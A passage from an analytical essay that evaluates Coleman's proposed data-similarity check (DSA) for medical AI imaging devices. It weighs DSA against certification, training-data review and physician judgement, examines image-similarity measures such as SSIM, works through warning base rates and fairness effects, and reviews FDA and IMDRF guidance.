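A certifier would test the device on new patients. Coleman objects that this requires expert-labeled images from many kinds of patients and scanners, which could make certification too expensive for rural hospitals. The result would describe performance across a population rather than for one patient, and could go out of date when the manufacturer changed the device.

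The best reply is that certification tests whether a device gives right answers, which DSA does not do. Most of Coleman's own evidence concerns the lack of such tests. He cites Daniel Windecker's 2025 study of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices, which found reports of clinical performance studies for only about half. He also cites Branden Lee and colleagues, who found more recalls per device where there was no clinical validation. Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices to registered prospective trials, and found evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission for just three. Knowing that a patient is ordinary offers little reassurance if nobody has shown that the device works for ordinary patients.

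The objections about cost and updates are also weaker than Coleman suggests. He expects DSA to be cheap because many customers would share the development costs, but they could share the cost of a certificate too. As for updates, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer specifies future changes and seeks authorisation for them in advance. A certifier could similarly specify the tests that each new version must pass. Coleman acknowledges in his comparison table that certification could be combined with monitoring after the device is on sale, and that DSA would need a new analysis whenever the training data changed.

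Reviewing the training data is cheaper, since the reviewer doesn't need to collect new patients' images. Coleman mainly objects that a demographically varied collection can still contain very similar images. For example, a manufacturer might include patients of every age and ethnicity but scan them all on one machine. This is a good argument against reviews that cover only demographics. A thorough review would also look at hospitals and scanner manufacturers, as the data-quality framework that Coleman quotes does.

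A review can also find errors that DSA would miss. If 500 training images have the wrong diagnosis, a patient who closely resembles them will look familiar. And if a reviewer finds a gap before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer can collect more images to fill it, whereas DSA would keep issuing warnings about the same gap. (The paper's comparison table is inconsistent here. It states that a review doesn't require many new patient samples, then counts the expense of acquiring them against it.)

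The third alternative is for the physician to read the manufacturer's description of the training data and decide whether the device suits the patient. Coleman doubts that physicians would do this consistently, given how often they neglect drug labels, and he expects some manufacturers to disclose little. Both doubts are reasonable, but the physician may know something important that the image doesn't show, such as a genetic disorder or the result of an examination. In the wrist-fracture study, for example, doctors ordered CT scans for patients whose X-rays looked much like those of healthy people. DSA also leaves the final decision to the physician, so it would not remove the inconsistency.

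### Do general image measures capture what matters?

Coleman suggests starting DSA with existing measures of image similarity, most of them designed for other purposes. DSA would not use the device's own embedding because, he argues, copying the way each device extracts features would expose trade secrets and require an expensive custom version for every device.

One is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to judge how much an image had deteriorated, for example after compression. For two patches of an image, x and y, the standard formula is

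SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is the variance of its brightness, and σ_xy is the covariance, which is high when the same positions are bright in both patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. To compare whole images, a program usually averages the scores of many small patches.

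The covariance makes SSIM depend on alignment. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between light and dark, and a second row is the same pattern shifted by one pixel. The averages and variances are equal, but every light pixel lines up with a dark one, so SSIM is close to −1, the lowest possible value. A photograph and its compressed copy are already aligned, but two patients' livers differ in shape and position, so their scans could score poorly even if the device would analyze both correctly.

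SSIM can also miss a small but important finding. Suppose a scan of 500 by 500 pixels contains an unusual nodule of 10 by 10 pixels, and the program compares patches of 11 by 11 pixels at every position. Only 400 of the 240,100 patches would touch the nodule. If the similarity in those 400 fell from 1 to 0, the average would fall by less than 0.002, which is far too little to notice among the ordinary differences between patients.

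Coleman also lists SIFT, which finds matching features in two images regardless of size and rotation. This helps recognise the same building in two photographs, but in medicine, an organ's size can itself be abnormal. The liver CT model's most common fault was leaving out part of an enlarged left lobe, and a measure that ignores size might not flag an enlarged lobe as unusual.

Networks trained on general images are another option, but in the stomach-biopsy study, nearest-neighbour distance worked much worse with a network trained on everyday photographs than with one trained on pathology slides. The Fréchet Radiomic Distance, also on Coleman's list, might do better on scans because it was designed for radiology.

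General measures are probably best at detecting differences in equipment. A new scanner can change the brightness, contrast and resolution of every image, and Coleman presents sensitivity to these changes as an advantage of DSA. This sensitivity would be an advantage if the changes also caused errors. But if the device's software already corrects for brightness, a DSA score that includes brightness would produce false warnings.

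Coleman acknowledges that an outlier verdict "does not predict a generalization failure" and that researchers would need to test where to set the threshold. The first limitation matters because a physician mainly wants to know whether the device's output will be wrong. Even distances computed from a model's own embedding can fail to predict errors, as the liver CT tests showed, and DSA would use less information about what the device responds to.

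### How many warnings would be right?

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients on whom a device is used are unlike those in its training data. A detector with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 18 of them and misses two. With 95 per cent specificity, it also flags 5 per cent of the other 980 patients, which is 49 people. Of the 67 patients flagged, only 18, or 27 per cent, are flagged correctly.

Raising the specificity to 99 per cent would cut the false warnings to about 10, so about 65 per cent of warnings would be correct. The share of correct warnings is also higher where unfamiliar patients are more common. At a specialist hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients were unfamiliar, the original detector would give 180 correct warnings and 40 false ones, so 82 per cent would be correct.

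Even when the detector correctly flags a patient as unfamiliar, the device may still read that patient correctly. Suppose the device misreads 30 per cent of unfamiliar patients and 5 per cent of familiar ones. Among the original 1,000 patients, it misreads 6 unfamiliar patients and 49 familiar ones. If, within each group, the detector is no more likely to flag misread patients than others, its 67 warnings cover about 8 of the 55 misread patients. Flagging 67 patients at random would cover about 4, so the detector does roughly twice as well as chance. But it misses the other 47, and the device would have read 59 of the 67 flagged patients correctly.

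In this example, the device is wrong for about 12 per cent of flagged patients and 5 per cent of the others. A pilot with 1,000 patients could estimate the 12 per cent figure only to within about eight percentage points. With 10,000 patients, the margin would be about two and a half points. Coleman suggests a pilot in the Veterans Health Administration, which serves more than nine million veterans at 1,380 facilities, so finding enough patients should not be the main difficulty. Confirming the right answer for each patient would be harder, because it requires expert labelling, which he counts as a cost of certification.

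### Selective deployment: protection or denial of a benefit?

Coleman's proposal builds on selective deployment, an idea from Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu's *The Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare* (2024). As Coleman summarises it, they argue that it is sometimes best to use a tool for groups in which it performs well and withhold it from groups in which it will probably perform badly or unpredictably. They see this as a compromise between delaying the tool and quickly releasing it for general use.

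The first example is a program that predicts the course of breast cancer and was trained only on data from women. Waiting for enough data on men, who get the disease much less often, could deprive many women of a useful tool. Using it for men straight away could harm them. Under selective deployment, women would get the tool and men would continue to receive the usual care.

The second example, a skin-disease program trained mostly on lighter skin, is less clear. About 30 light-skinned patients have melanoma for every dark-skinned patient who does, so data on darker skin are scarce. The program gives more false positives for darker-skinned patients, which would send more of them to specialists. Withholding it from them would spare some a needless appointment, but others could miss an appointment at which a specialist would have found cancer.

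Withholding a tool protects a patient only if the care they would get without it is better. Suppose doctors alone make errors in 20 per cent of breast-cancer cases, and the tool lowers this to 10 per cent for women and 15 per cent for men. The tool is worse for men than for women, but withholding it from men would still harm them. If it raised the error rate for men to 30 per cent, withholding it would protect them. DSA can't distinguish these situations, because it measures neither the tool's accuracy nor the quality of care without it.

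Coleman would improve on selective deployment by judging each patient separately. Someone from a poorly represented group could still use the device if their image resembled those in its training data, and someone from a well-represented group could get a warning if theirs did not. This seems fairer than excluding all men or everyone with dark skin. But similar images don't guarantee similar outcomes. If a man's tumour looked just like a woman's but spread faster, DSA would give no warning and the prediction could be wrong.

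Individual scores can also produce unequal results for groups. Suppose a clinic has 900 light-skinned patients and 100 dark-skinned ones, and DSA flags 5 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. Dark-skinned patients would make up 10 per cent of the clinic but 40 per cent of those flagged. If the clinic did not use the device on flagged patients, dark-skinned patients would miss its benefits six times as often as light-skinned ones, even though DSA was never given their skin tone.

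Coleman wants DSA to be affordable for rural and poorly funded hospitals, but those hospitals may have the oldest scanners. If DSA rated the older images as unusual, physicians there would get the most warnings and have the fewest specialists to consult. A hospital could reduce this risk by first running the device on flagged patients without showing physicians the output. It could then compare the output with confirmed diagnoses to see whether the warnings were justified.

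### How clinicians might respond

Coleman presents DSA as a way to help physicians make better-informed decisions, but his paper does not test how they would use the warnings. The closest evidence from the earlier cases is the study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its output. A DSA warning would be clearer than a missing output, because the physician would learn from it that the device may not suit the patient. The absence of a warning might be more dangerous than a warning, if physicians took it to mean that the output was reliable. In the example above, 47 of the 55 mistakes came without a warning.

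The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their approaches, warns of automation bias in its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system over one's own knowledge. The framework also mentions the opposite problem, dismissing a system's output too readily, and the fatigue caused by too many alerts or too much checking.

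These risks affect Coleman's three options differently. A physician who does not use the device avoids automation bias, because the DSA warning comes before the device produces any output. A physician who uses the device with less trust may still find it hard to disregard a confident answer on the screen. A physician who seeks separate confirmation avoids relying on either the device or the warning alone, but confirmation takes time. With the detector in the example, a radiologist who read 50 scans a day would get about three warnings, and on average fewer than one would concern a truly unfamiliar patient. After a few weeks, some radiologists would probably stop checking.

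A trial could measure the warning's effect by randomizing whether physicians see it for each flagged patient, then comparing the accuracy of their final diagnoses. The IMDRF draft recommends that manufacturers consider studying how well clinicians and devices perform together, which testing the DSA score alone would not show.

### What regulators' documents say about unfamiliar inputs

Regulators have recognised the problem, but much of their guidance on it is still in draft. The US document that addresses it most directly is a draft guidance on AI devices issued in January 2025 (FDA, 2025). The agency warns that a device can be sensitive to differences between its development data and the data it receives in practice. It recommends that manufacturers describe the device's inputs and, where relevant, list the compatible scanners or other input devices and the procedures for acquiring the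 data.

FDA's priority list for fiscal 2026 put the final version of this guidance on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027, so the guidance was still a draft then. Even final FDA guidance, including the 2025 guidance on planned changes, generally creates no legal obligations.

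The binding rules the draft cites are more general. As they stood in January 2025, they required manufacturers to make sure a device met its users' needs and intended uses, including by testing it under actual or simulated conditions. This duty to validate the device's design is different from checking whether each new patient resembles the training data.

The IMDRF document, dated 7 April 2026, is also a draft and states that it is not meant as regulation or guidance. It names out-of-distribution inputs as a risk and suggests that manufacturers have a way to determine whether each hospital's data meet the device's requirements, test how the model handles outliers and noisy data, and tell users the model's limits. If manufacturers can't adequately represent a group in the data, it suggests that they disclose this and consider safeguards such as extra validation at the hospital.

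DSA would fit these recommendations, and its individual similarity score might also flag a patient with unusual anatomy who was scanned on an approved machine, which a list of compatible scanners can't do. But the IMDRF draft leaves the choice of method to manufacturers, and regulators would have little reason to prefer DSA without evidence that it works.

Coleman argues that DSA would not itself need FDA approval, because it assesses whether a device is suitable and does not perform the medical task. That may be right for a separate tool that only gives advice. It seems less certain if a manufacturer builds DSA into the device and uses it to block outputs, because the check would then affect which patients receive a result.

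DSA can also be harder to apply to medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA paper notes that such devices can accept open-ended inputs, and that many rely on another company's model, with little information about its training data. A manufacturer in that position might be able to compare a patient only with its own testing data, and the DSA score would then lack two of its four parts.
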